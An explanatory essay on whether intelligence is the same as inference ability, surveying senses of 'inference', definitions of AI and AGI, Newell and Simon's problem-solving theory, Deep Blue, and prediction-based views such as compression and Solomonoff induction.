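# Is Intelligence the Same as Inference Ability? How AI Research Defines General Intelligence

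## What "inference" and "intelligence" mean in this question

AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Some treat it as the ability to draw correct conclusions, predict, or solve problems, which are all forms of inference or close to it. Others hold that an intelligent being must also learn, act, exercise judgment or reflect on its goals, and a few doubt that the word refers to a single ability. Surveys have collected more than seventy definitions. The disagreement matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system whose intelligence works across many kinds of task, often at the human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares prominent definitions of AGI and finds that they measure different quantities. One measures performance on tasks, another how a system's profile of abilities compares with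 that of a well-educated adult, and another how efficiently the system acquires new skills. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Whether a program that can only prove theorems counts as intelligent depends on what "intelligence" means. Given some axioms and a statement, the program searches for a chain of steps from one to the other, each allowed by a rule of logic, and prints the proof if it finds one. It cannot learn from its proofs, pick a theorem worth proving or recognise a face. Someone who thinks of intelligence as correct reasoning will call this program intelligent, at least within its field, while someone else will group it with pocket calculators. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, reports the intuition behind the second view, which is that most people do not regard a program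 for sorting or arithmetic as intelligent. They feel the same about solving a problem by trying every possibility in turn, even where that method works perfectly. Yet Wang also lists theorem proving among the techniques with which computer scientists have identified AI.

Part of this quarrel is about intelligence. The rest is about inference, a word that philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and engineers use in different ways.

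### Four uses of the word "inference"

Philosophers usually use "inference" to mean reasoning, in which a person starts from premises or evidence and forms a new belief or gives up an old one. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian excludes processes that run automatically and below awareness. He also sets a "Taking Condition", quoted in Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The theorem prover may not infer anything by this standard, since it is hard to say what in the program would take one line to support the next.

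Other philosophers think this requirement is too strict. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* objects that it demands too much intellect of the reasoner and has trouble accounting for unreflective reasoning. *Inferential transitions* gives a looser account, in which inference is at its core a move between sentence-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the system's architecture. The theorem prover comes much closer to fitting this account, if its formulas count as mental representations.

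Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "inference" to mean estimating something unknown from data. The American philosopher Charles Peirce gives an example in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). If you count the letters in an English book and find that about 11¼ per cent are e's and 8½ per cent are t's, and half a dozen other English texts give the same result, you may infer that nearly the same proportions hold in any English text of some length. A language model, an AI system that predicts text, uses regularities of this sort, but far more of them and far subtler ones. Such an estimate is good if it is accurate, whether or not anyone holds a premise in mind.

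Vision psychologists use "inference" in their own sense. The same pattern of light at the eye can have many causes, so a dark patch may be a shadow, a hole or someone's hair. *Recognizing why vision is inferential* (2022) sets out the classic argument that, because the light alone does not determine its cause, what we see must be a conclusion from premises about the light and the visible world. The idea is usually credited to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German scientist, but Cavanagh notes in *Unconscious Inference* (2025) that Ibn al-Haytham had it some 800 years earlier. According to Cavanagh, the visual system reaches an interpretation within a tenth to a third of a second, before the person is aware of the result. If a blue rectangle hides the middle of a horse and the outlines line up on either side, people see one absurdly long horse, even though they have never seen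 such an animal. Knowledge also does little to change what people see, so someone who knows that the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal in length still sees them as unequal.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as inference. *Literal Perceptual Inference* argues that it does, in the full ordinary sense, while Boghossian's definition excludes it. The psychologist James Gibson and his followers went further and denied that perception involves any inference, because they thought the scene itself carries enough information. Cavanagh answers with ambiguous images, where the same input supports two percepts and the visual system must select one. These images give good reason to think some selection takes place, but they don't settle whether every selection of this kind is an inference.

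Engineers use "inference" differently, to mean running a trained model on an input to compute an output of any kind. A model that generates a picture of a cat is performing inference in this sense. "Inference-time scaling" means letting a trained model use more computing power on each answer. The phrase refers to the extra computing, though the model may well reason better as a result.

Inference contrasts with training, the earlier phase that sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. Training a language model usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives passages from a huge body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, which selects for good prediction of existing text. The second stage is usually reinforcement learning.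 The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a checking program or some other grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes outputs like the successful ones more probable. This selects for success at the task, however the model achieves it. Developers normally leave the weights fixed once people are using the model.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians commonly divide inference into three kinds, and Boghossian's rainy morning can illustrate them all.

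His own version is a deduction, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion: if it rained last night, the streets are wet; it rained last night; therefore, the streets are wet.

Now suppose someone has recorded that the streets were wet on the morning after each of the last forty rainy nights. It is induction to conclude that rain in general leaves the streets wet, or that they will be wet after the next rainy night. The conclusion goes beyond the forty cases and could be false, for example if a warm wind dries the streets after a brief shower.

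Finally, someone who wakes up, sees wet streets and concludes that it rained overnight is using abduction. A burst water main or a street-cleaning truck could also account for the water, but rain explains it best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) says that induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction appeals, explicitly or implicitly, to what would explain the facts. Both are fallible, and new information can undo their conclusions. If a neighbour mentions that the cleaning truck came at dawn, the case for rain weakens, although none of the original evidence was wrong. Extra premises never invalidate a valid deduction, so new information can't undo the theorem prover's proofs. But because it uses only deduction, it can't infer from wet streets that it rained.

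AI researchers need to distinguish two meanings of abduction. In modern philosophy it mostly means choosing the best of several explanations. Peirce, who coined the term, used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his scheme: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before the inference starts. The modern version has a related problem, since the best explanation considered may be, in Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". Cavanagh similarly points out that Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, ranks existing hypotheses but does not produce new ones.

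Wet streets have only a few candidate explanations, all familiar. There were more candidates, and less familiar ones, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century. Two astronomers, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, independently proposed an unseen planet, which was later found and named Neptune. Erik Larson is referring to this step, coming up with the right candidate, when he argues that nobody knows how to program abduction.

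### Three claims, and what would refute them

The strongest position is the identity claim, that intelligence and inference ability are the same thing. One clear counterexample would refute it, such as a system that draws conclusions superbly but that nobody, on reflection, would call intelligent, or a creature that is clearly intelligent but infers badly. The theorem prover is an obvious candidate for the first. A defender can reply, though, that it performs only one of the three kinds of inference, and over a tiny range of subjects, so its overall inference ability is small.

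The core claim, which is more modest, is that inference ability is the main part of intelligence and largely explains the rest. A single exception does little to weaken this claim. A critic would have to show that other abilities, such as learning quickly or choosing sensible actions, vary independently of inference ability across a wide range of people, animals or machines. Evidence that some further ability explains both inference and the rest would also count against it.

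The weakest view is that inference is one of several parts of intelligence and is no more important than the others. Finding intelligence that involves no inference would refute this view. Showing that the other parts are really inference under different names would also refute it, and would support the claim that intelligence and inference are the same.

The identity claim faces a dilemma over how broadly to define "inference". Peirce shows how broad the definition can be. In the 1868 essay he set out to reduce "all mental action to the formula of valid reasoning", on the principle that one should not assume a second faculty while reasoning can still explain the facts. He sorted fallacies into four classes and argued that each fits the formula. For example, a person who starts from a false premise may still reason correctly from it, and a person who confuses two propositions has noticed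 a resemblance and made a weak hypothesis out of it. Peirce also argued that a sensation functions as a hypothesis, because it replaces a complicated set of impressions on the nerves with something simple. He even included anxiety, as the feeling that arises when someone weighs the probabilities and can reach no fixed conclusion about the future.

If Peirce is right, the claim that intelligence is inference is true but tells us very little, because confused thinking and bad temper are inference too.

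If "inference" means only formal reasoning, which applies explicit rules to stated premises, the claim that intelligence is inference ability becomes more substantive. It then implies that a theorem prover has what matters for intelligence, and that a nurse's ability to notice that a patient is about to get worse counts as intelligence only to the extent that someone could recast it as a formal argument. That is a strong claim, and it may well be false.

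The identity claim concerns inference *ability*, which comes in degrees, so even on Peirce's wide usage one could hold that more intelligent minds infer better. This has content once the speaker explains what "better" means, whether more true conclusions, more accurate predictions or the same conclusions from less evidence. But the claim then depends mostly on the chosen measure, and different measures may rank the same systems differently. Another option is an intermediate definition of inference as reaching a conclusion from premises, evidence or a model of the world. This includes reasoning and statistical prediction, excludes wanting things, setting goals and moving limbs, and leaves open whether vision counts. Whichever sense one picks has to stay fixed, because defending the identity claim in the broad sense and then applying it in the narrow one is an easy way to make it look both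 true and important.

### How to judge a definition

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people currently use a word, from a working definition, which prescribes a use for some purpose, such as setting the goal of a research project. To compare working definitions, Wang borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 book on probability. Carnap proposed them for explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of astronomers' 2006 decision that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

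Carnap's first criterion is similarity to the old concept. The new concept should be usable in most cases where people used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. In an example of his that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* repeats, biologists stopped classing whales as fish because that suited their research. But a new concept can differ too much from the old one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), which applies the same criteria to six definitions, imagines someone defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to intelligence. Wang argues that a definition must fit a normal human being, or it is about something else. He also rejects definitions that only a human being could satisfy, because they rule out intelligent animals and machines in advance, and definitions that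 fit everything, because so broad a concept becomes "vacant and trivial".

Wang takes exactness to mean that intelligence must not be defined with words such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless those words are defined first. Carnap considered a concept fruitful if it appeared in many laws or theorems. For Wang, a fruitful definition should guide design by helping researchers decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. Simplicity comes last, and for Carnap it mattered only once the other criteria were satisfied. All four criteria are matters of degree and they often conflict, so Wang concedes that the final choice depends on how each researcher subjectively weighs them.

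To show how much working definitions of intelligence differ, Wang describes any agent by its sequences of percepts (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). Calling a computer intelligent then means saying that it is similar to a human in some respect. Wang finds five such respects in the field, and inference plays a different role in each.

| Wang's perspective | What must resemble the human case | Place of inference |
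|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A, as in a simulated brain | Whatever place it has in the brain |
| Behaviour | P and A, as in Turing's imitation game | Needed only so far as outward behaviour depends on it |
| Capability | The solution (an action) to a given problem (a percept) | Optional, since any route to the solution will do |
| Function | The mapping from problem to solution in one faculty, such as planning | One faculty beside perception, learning and others |
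| Principle | The mapping from a whole history of percepts to a whole course of action | Possibly central, depending on the principle |

Wang's own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, belongs in the last row. Wang denies that researchers could eventually combine the five kinds of definition into one account, because each sets a different goal and progress towards one need not bring progress towards another. Chen recounts that Carnap found people using "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and concluded that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may likewise refer to several concepts that no broader concept covers.

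The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact scientific one does not solve the philosophical problem but only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when that vagueness is removed. Strawson's objection has some force for intelligence, because people who ask whether a machine is intelligent have the everyday concept in mind, and a researcher who redefines the word may answer a different question. The similarity criterion offers some protection against this, depending on how much weight the researcher gives it.

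By these standards, the identity claim does well on simplicity. Its narrow form is also exact, since logic supplies the definitions, but it departs from ordinary use, as the theorem prover shows. Its broad form is hardly fruitful, because a definition that covers all of cognition gives a researcher no reason to build one system rather than another. Taken purely as a proposal about how to use a word, the identity claim cannot be false, only less useful than its rivals, and a counterexample shows that it is less similar to ordinary use. The core claim, that inference largely explains learning and judgment, is a question of fact once someone has settled what counts as each.

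## Intelligence as problem solving

Most early AI researchers thought of intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University took this idea further than anyone else, first in programs and then in a general theory.

In their theory, a problem consists of a start state, a goal state and a set of operators, the permitted ways of changing one state into another. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the start state is the scrambled tiles, the goal state is the tiles in order, and each operator slides a tile into the gap. Solving the puzzle means finding a sequence of operators that leads from start to goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible moves at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975)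 said that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. A system does so with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually point towards a solution but can fail. Heuristics work only if the problem has some pattern they can use. If solutions were scattered at random, a system could find one sooner than another system only by luck, not by being more intelligent.

### Means-ends analysis

Newell and Simon introduced the General Problem Solver in about 1957. They took many of its basic mechanisms from recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. The program relied on a heuristic called means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an operator that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator didn't fit the current state, the program set a subgoal of changing the state until it did.

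An online summary, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces part of a short run in which the program turned one logical formula into another. If the letters in the formulas stood for statements about the weather, the task would be to turn "It is cold, and if it isn't raining, it is snowing" into "It is snowing or raining, and it is cold".

| Current statement | Difference from the goal | Operator |
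|---|---|---|
| It is cold, and if it isn't raining, it is snowing | "Cold" is on the left instead of the right | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| If it isn't raining, it is snowing, and it is cold | The left side is an "if" instead of an "or" | Replace "if not A, then B" with "A or B" |
| It is raining or snowing, and it is cold | "Raining" comes before "snowing" | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
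| It is snowing or raining, and it is cold | None | Stop |

At the second line, the program first tried another operator, which didn't fit a statement containing "if". To make it fit, the program would have had to remove the "if", which was the problem it was already trying to solve. It rejected this subgoal as no easier than the original one and moved on to the operator that worked.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

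In the Turing lecture, Newell and Simon also proposed that physical symbol systems are the kind of thing that can be intelligent. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains structures built from symbols and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. A symbol structure can designate an object, which means the system can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. It can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers closely resemble such systems, and Newell and Simon believed that human beings are physical symbol systems.

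Newell and Simon hypothesised in 1976 that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

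Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim. They cited the growing list of programs that could do something intelligent as evidence for sufficiency, and psychologists' success in modelling human thought with symbols as evidence for necessity. They also argued that there was no equally specific rival theory. That argument no longer holds, because today's neural networks learn numerical weights from data, and nobody writes their knowledge down as symbol structures. One could defend the hypothesis by pointing out that these networks run on ordinary computers, which manipulate symbols, but that would abandon Newell and Simon's explicit claim about the architecture of intelligence, which went beyond saying that a universal computer could produce it.

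The hypothesis is not the identity claim. Newell and Simon denied that there is a single "intelligence principle", just as biologists deny that there is a vital principle behind life. But they equated intelligence with the ability to extract information about a problem's structure and use it to reach a solution as directly as possible. This is very close to inference in the intermediate sense (reaching conclusions from evidence or a model), so their theory fits the core claim fairly well.

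### Representing the world and finding the answer

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes approached intelligence through logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they call an entity intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs to, and can do what its goals demand and its body permits. They divide intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world in a form where solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions and decides what to do. For example, a complete railway timetable determines the fastest route from Lisbon to Warsaw, but a traveller still has to find it.

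McCarthy and Hayes contrast two imaginary programs. The "reasoning program" looks for a course of action that it can prove will achieve its goal, then carries it out. The "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", relies on a person to supply the proof one step at a time. It checks each step and acts if the proof is sound. Both programs need a good representation of the world. This turned out to be very hard to write down, partly because of the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

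The Missouri program shows that the phrase "inference ability" is ambiguous. The program never accepts a bad argument, so in one sense its inference is perfect, but it can't find an argument of its own. In a later lecture, McCarthy assigned the rules for drawing legitimate conclusions to the epistemological part and the problem of search to the heuristic part. Anyone who says that intelligence is inference ability presumably means both drawing legitimate conclusions and searching for them, and the claim is plausible mostly because it includes the ability to find good arguments.

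### When search is inference

The weather example is a proof as well as a search. Each line follows logically from the one before, so the states are statements, the operators are rules of inference, and the proof is a path through the space of statements. The same description applies to any deduction.

Much search is not deduction, however. One way to solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 12 is to try 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, until 3 makes both sides equal 18. Checking each number takes a little deduction, but the choice of which number to try next doesn't follow from anything. Another way is to subtract 2x from both sides, leaving 3x + 3 = 12, then subtract 3, leaving 3x = 9, and then divide by 3. Each of these steps is a deduction that also removes a difference between the equation and the form "x = a number". Newell and Simon, who discuss the general version of this equation, would not call the guessing method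 intelligent. Sliding a tile isn't a deduction either, since it changes the puzzle without drawing a conclusion about it. McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning program would deduce the effect of the slide in advance, but a search program can try the move on an internal copy of the board and check the result.

Logic also doesn't determine which of the permitted steps to take. According to Newell and Simon, the theorem provers of their time kept failing because the number of possible steps exploded, so researchers added heuristics they had at first resisted. Another of their examples is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes, each two squares in size, after two diagonally opposite corners have been cut off. Someone with enough patience could try every arrangement and find that none works. But it can also be shown without trying any, because each domino covers one square of each colour,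 while the missing corners are the same colour and leave 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

Both methods validly reach the same conclusion, and the longer one takes far more inferences, but people credit whoever thought of the colours with intelligence. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and the same holds for the number of correct inferences. Someone who equates intelligence with inference ability can reply that thinking of the colours is itself an inference, a guess about what would help. That may be right, but Newell and Simon did not explain how a system might make such a guess, and they called the discovery of new representations "largely unexplored territory".

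### Chess and the moving target

If intelligence is problem solving, researchers can test for it by choosing a problem that seems to require intelligence and building a machine to solve it. The favourite problem was chess, which Shannon (1950) recommended in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because people generally think that playing well requires thought. Shannon predicted that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking.

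In Shannon's basic method, the program lists its own moves and the opponent's replies, and scores each resulting position, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and so on. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best worst outcome. In an example with three possible moves, the worst outcomes are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move. The program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 of them, and that a machine examining a million a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its opening move.

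Newell and Simon therefore expected good play to depend on selectivity. They noted that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches and rely instead on recognising about 50,000 patterns. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further, guessing that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

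In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million move sequences a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not discuss anything. After an earlier match, which Kasparov won, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer questions such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

People had already begun to respond in the two ways Shannon had predicted. After the first match, Simon admitted he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking because it combined brute force with some selectivity. Hofstadter told the same reporter, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

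McCarthy blamed the way researchers had used chess. Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet colleague, had called chess the fruit fly of AI, and McCarthy complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing (quoted in HiLobrow, *Chess Match (11)*, 2010). McCarthy thought the resulting programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding (Chessprogramming wiki, *Artificial Intelligence*).

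McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent but rejected the popular argument that this was because its search was "blind". Any explanation of intelligence must explain it in terms of parts that are not themselves intelligent, and single neurons are as blind as Deep Blue's calculations. McDermott instead thought Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, because it could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

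This seems the best answer to the charge that critics change the definition whenever a machine meets it. Breadth was part of the definition long before Deep Blue. McCarthy and Hayes required answers to "a wide variety of questions" in 1969, and Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about behaviour in any real situation. The mistake was to take chess as evidence of breadth because, in people, skill at chess comes with many other abilities. François Chollet later made the related criticism that skill at a task shows little about how a system acquired it. Deep Blue is also a harder case for the identity claim than the theorem prover. It reached conclusions about the best move from a model of the game, and did this better than the human champion, yet few people thought it intelligent. The identity claim holds only if inference ability includes the ability to infer about many different things.

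Some changes of standard are harder to defend. Less than a week after news broke in November 2026 that AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacked real creativity because it had never come up with a question of that importance. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose redefining proof so that it must give people insight and understanding. It is reasonable to want understanding from mathematics, but a machine can solve a problem without providing it. Raising a standard after learning how a machine met the old one is fair, provided the new standard identifies something the machine can't do and would count in its favour if it later could.

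### Who poses the problem?

Häggström's colleague also repeated an older objection, that machines solve only the problems people have prepared for them. The General Problem Solver could not start until someone had described the states and the goal, specified the operators, listed the differences that mattered and filled in the table linking differences to operators. On this view, the person who prepared the problem did the part that required intelligence.

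*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) gives the fullest reply. It defines a problem as well structured to the extent that there is a mechanical test for a solution, the solver can represent every state, move and relevant piece of knowledge, the solver's model of the outside world is accurate, and all this takes a practicable amount of computation. Almost no real problem meets all these conditions. Even someone proving a theorem may borrow an idea from another proof that was not part of the original problem. A chess player has no practical test for the best move, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon says it is barely an exaggeration to claim that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised.

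This looks like a concession, but Simon has two answers to the objection. The shorter one, which he and Newell had given earlier, is that if all the real work lay in formulating a problem, a second problem of the same kind would be trivial. But someone who has solved one sliding-tile puzzle still has to work to solve another. This proves that solving a formulated problem takes work, but not that formulating one takes less, and Simon accepts that much of the effort goes into formulation.

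Simon's other answer is an account of how formulation might work. An architect designing a house starts with no definite test for a good design and no list of possible designs. But "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind support, roofing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and electricity. By the time the architect gets to the heating, the problem is the definite one of keeping the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, given how fast the walls lose heat. The whole task is ill structured, but at each moment the architect is working on a small, well-structured part of it. Simon concludes that a program like the General Problem Solver could do the same, without any new kind of process, if it had a large memory and a mechanism that detected features of the current problem and retrieved whatever was relevant.

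Simon's account makes it plausible that no sharp line separates the two kinds of problem. It explains less well how a solver structures a problem. The mechanism that retrieves relevant facts performs most of the task the critics had in mind, and Simon says little about how that mechanism would determine which facts are relevant. He also sets aside perception and, apart from mentioning a program that handled fairly simple written instructions, the understanding of language. Both are normally needed to turn a situation into a problem. Simon admitted that no program yet made much use of a very large memory.

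Language models have since filled part of this gap. They accept loosely worded requests, draw on an enormous store of learned material and break a task into parts, much as Simon's architect does. This supports his view that machines can solve ill-structured problems, though the models learned to do so by training on text, rather than through programmers adding a memory to something like the General Problem Solver.

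Simon's architect doesn't choose the problem, because a client has already asked for a house. AI research in mathematics and science still mostly works this way. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Newell and Simon's standard measures how well a system achieves "stated ends" and doesn't specify who states them, so a machine that never chose a problem could still be perfectly intelligent by that standard.

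## Intelligence as prediction

Some researchers treat prediction as the basis of intelligence, for two reasons. First, a system can learn by predicting without anyone preparing problems for it. A language model can check its prediction against the next word in a text, and an animal can check its own against what happens next. Second, prediction can be measured exactly, and engineers use this measure to train language models. Predicting is a kind of inference, since it means reaching a conclusion about what comes next from evidence or a model of the world. If these researchers are right, intelligence and inference ability are nearly the same thing.

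### Surprisal, perplexity and compression

Suppose a text begins "It rained last night, so" and continues "the streets are wet". Before each of the last four words, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual word a probability of p, its surprisal at that word is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Here are two models' results on the four words.

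| Word | First model | Surprisal | Second model | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| streets | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| are | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| wet | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Total | | 7 bits | | 4 bits |

The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal, which is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per word for the first model and 1 bit for the second. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, or about 3.4 for the first model and exactly 2 for the second. The loss is therefore also called "log-perplexity". On average, the second model was as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely words. Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published figures also use natural logarithms instead of bits. On that scale, the two losses would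 be 1.21 and 0.69, and the perplexities would stay the same.

The same numbers determine how far a program can compress the text. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first word a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the actual first word, divides that slice among the possible second words, and repeats this for the rest of the text. With the first model, the final slice is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128 wide, which takes about seven binary digits to identify. With the second model, the slice is 1/16 wide and takes about four. Anyone who has the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly. For long texts, the method gets within a couple of bits of the total surprisal, according to Greene (2026) in *Compression and Intelligence*, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

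A compressor can also serve as a predictor. To predict the next word, one can add each possible word to the text, compress the result, and measure how much the file grows. If a word adds three bits, the compressor has in effect given it a probability of 1/8. Pretraining lowers a model's average surprisal, so it trains the model to compress text, even if no one uses it for that.

Unpacking a compressed file also requires the model. If the model's size were not counted, a program that already contained all of Wikipedia could "compress" it to almost nothing. *tufazip* (He, 2026) therefore includes the program and its trained weights when it reports compressing a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, about 0.84 bits per byte. The weights take up only 4.33 million bytes, because the network does most of its learning as it processes the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning. Counting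 the model's size favours systems that learn quickly over those that start with a large store of facts. The loss figures that AI companies publish do not include the size of the model.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The total weight of some data x is

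M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 0 next.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 four times, then 1s forever. The shorter program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. If the next symbol is 1 instead, it rules out the shorter program, and the longer one gets all the weight. The real calculation includes infinitely many programs but works the same way.

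The method is ideal in the sense that its total surprisal is bounded if some program produces the data. A program n bits long contributes 2^−n to M(x) however long the data become, so the total surprisal can never exceed n bits, and after a while the predictor must be almost certain of nearly every symbol. A similar result holds when the data are partly random, provided some program can compute the probabilities. The choice of programming language affects the early predictions, but it changes the bound only by the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

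Solomonoff induction also avoids van Fraassen's worry about choosing the best of a bad lot of hypotheses. It considers every hypothesis that a computer could express, so nobody has to think of the right one.

However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all, so nobody can work out exactly which programs belong in the sum. No computable method can match Solomonoff induction either. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor does badly on the resulting sequence forever, while Solomonoff induction eventually predicts it correctly.

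If intelligence is inference ability, Solomonoff induction is about the most intelligent system anyone has defined. But it only predicts, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had to add actions and rewards to turn it into an ideal agent, AIXI. It also considers every hypothesis, and Newell and Simon thought intelligence avoids that kind of exhaustive search. A mind with limited time has to find good hypotheses without checking all the others, and Solomonoff's theory defines the right prediction but offers no practical way to make it.

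### Brains as prediction machines

Helmholtz's idea that seeing is unconscious inference has grown into a theory of the whole brain. In one version, predictive coding, higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower areas, which send back only the errors. This is a form of compression, because the lower areas don't need to report a signal that matches the prediction. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea to action. A brain can reduce its errors by changing its predictions, or by moving the body so the predictions come true. On this account, a person who feels cold and puts on a coat is correcting an error, because the brain predicted a comfortable temperature.

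Critics reply that an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room until it starved. Friston answers that evolution has given animals expectations of being fed, warm and active, so staying in the dark room would surprise them. This defends the theory by treating hunger as a kind of prediction. But if every want is a prediction, then all behaviour is prediction, and the theory, like Peirce's broad use of "inference", doesn't separate intelligent behaviour from any other kind, though it may be true of brains.

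### What it takes to predict text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting text takes more than a shallow skill. His example was a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To give that name a high probability, a model has to have followed the clues, since memorised passages don't help if the novel is new. The same applies to predicting the answer to "17 × 23 =", the last line of a proof or a doctor's diagnosis after a list of symptoms. People wrote much of the world's text by reasoning, so a good enough predictor of that text has to reach the same conclusions by some means.

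Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that the internet probably contains lists in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made such a list only had to multiply, but a model predicting each line from left to right would have to factorise the product.

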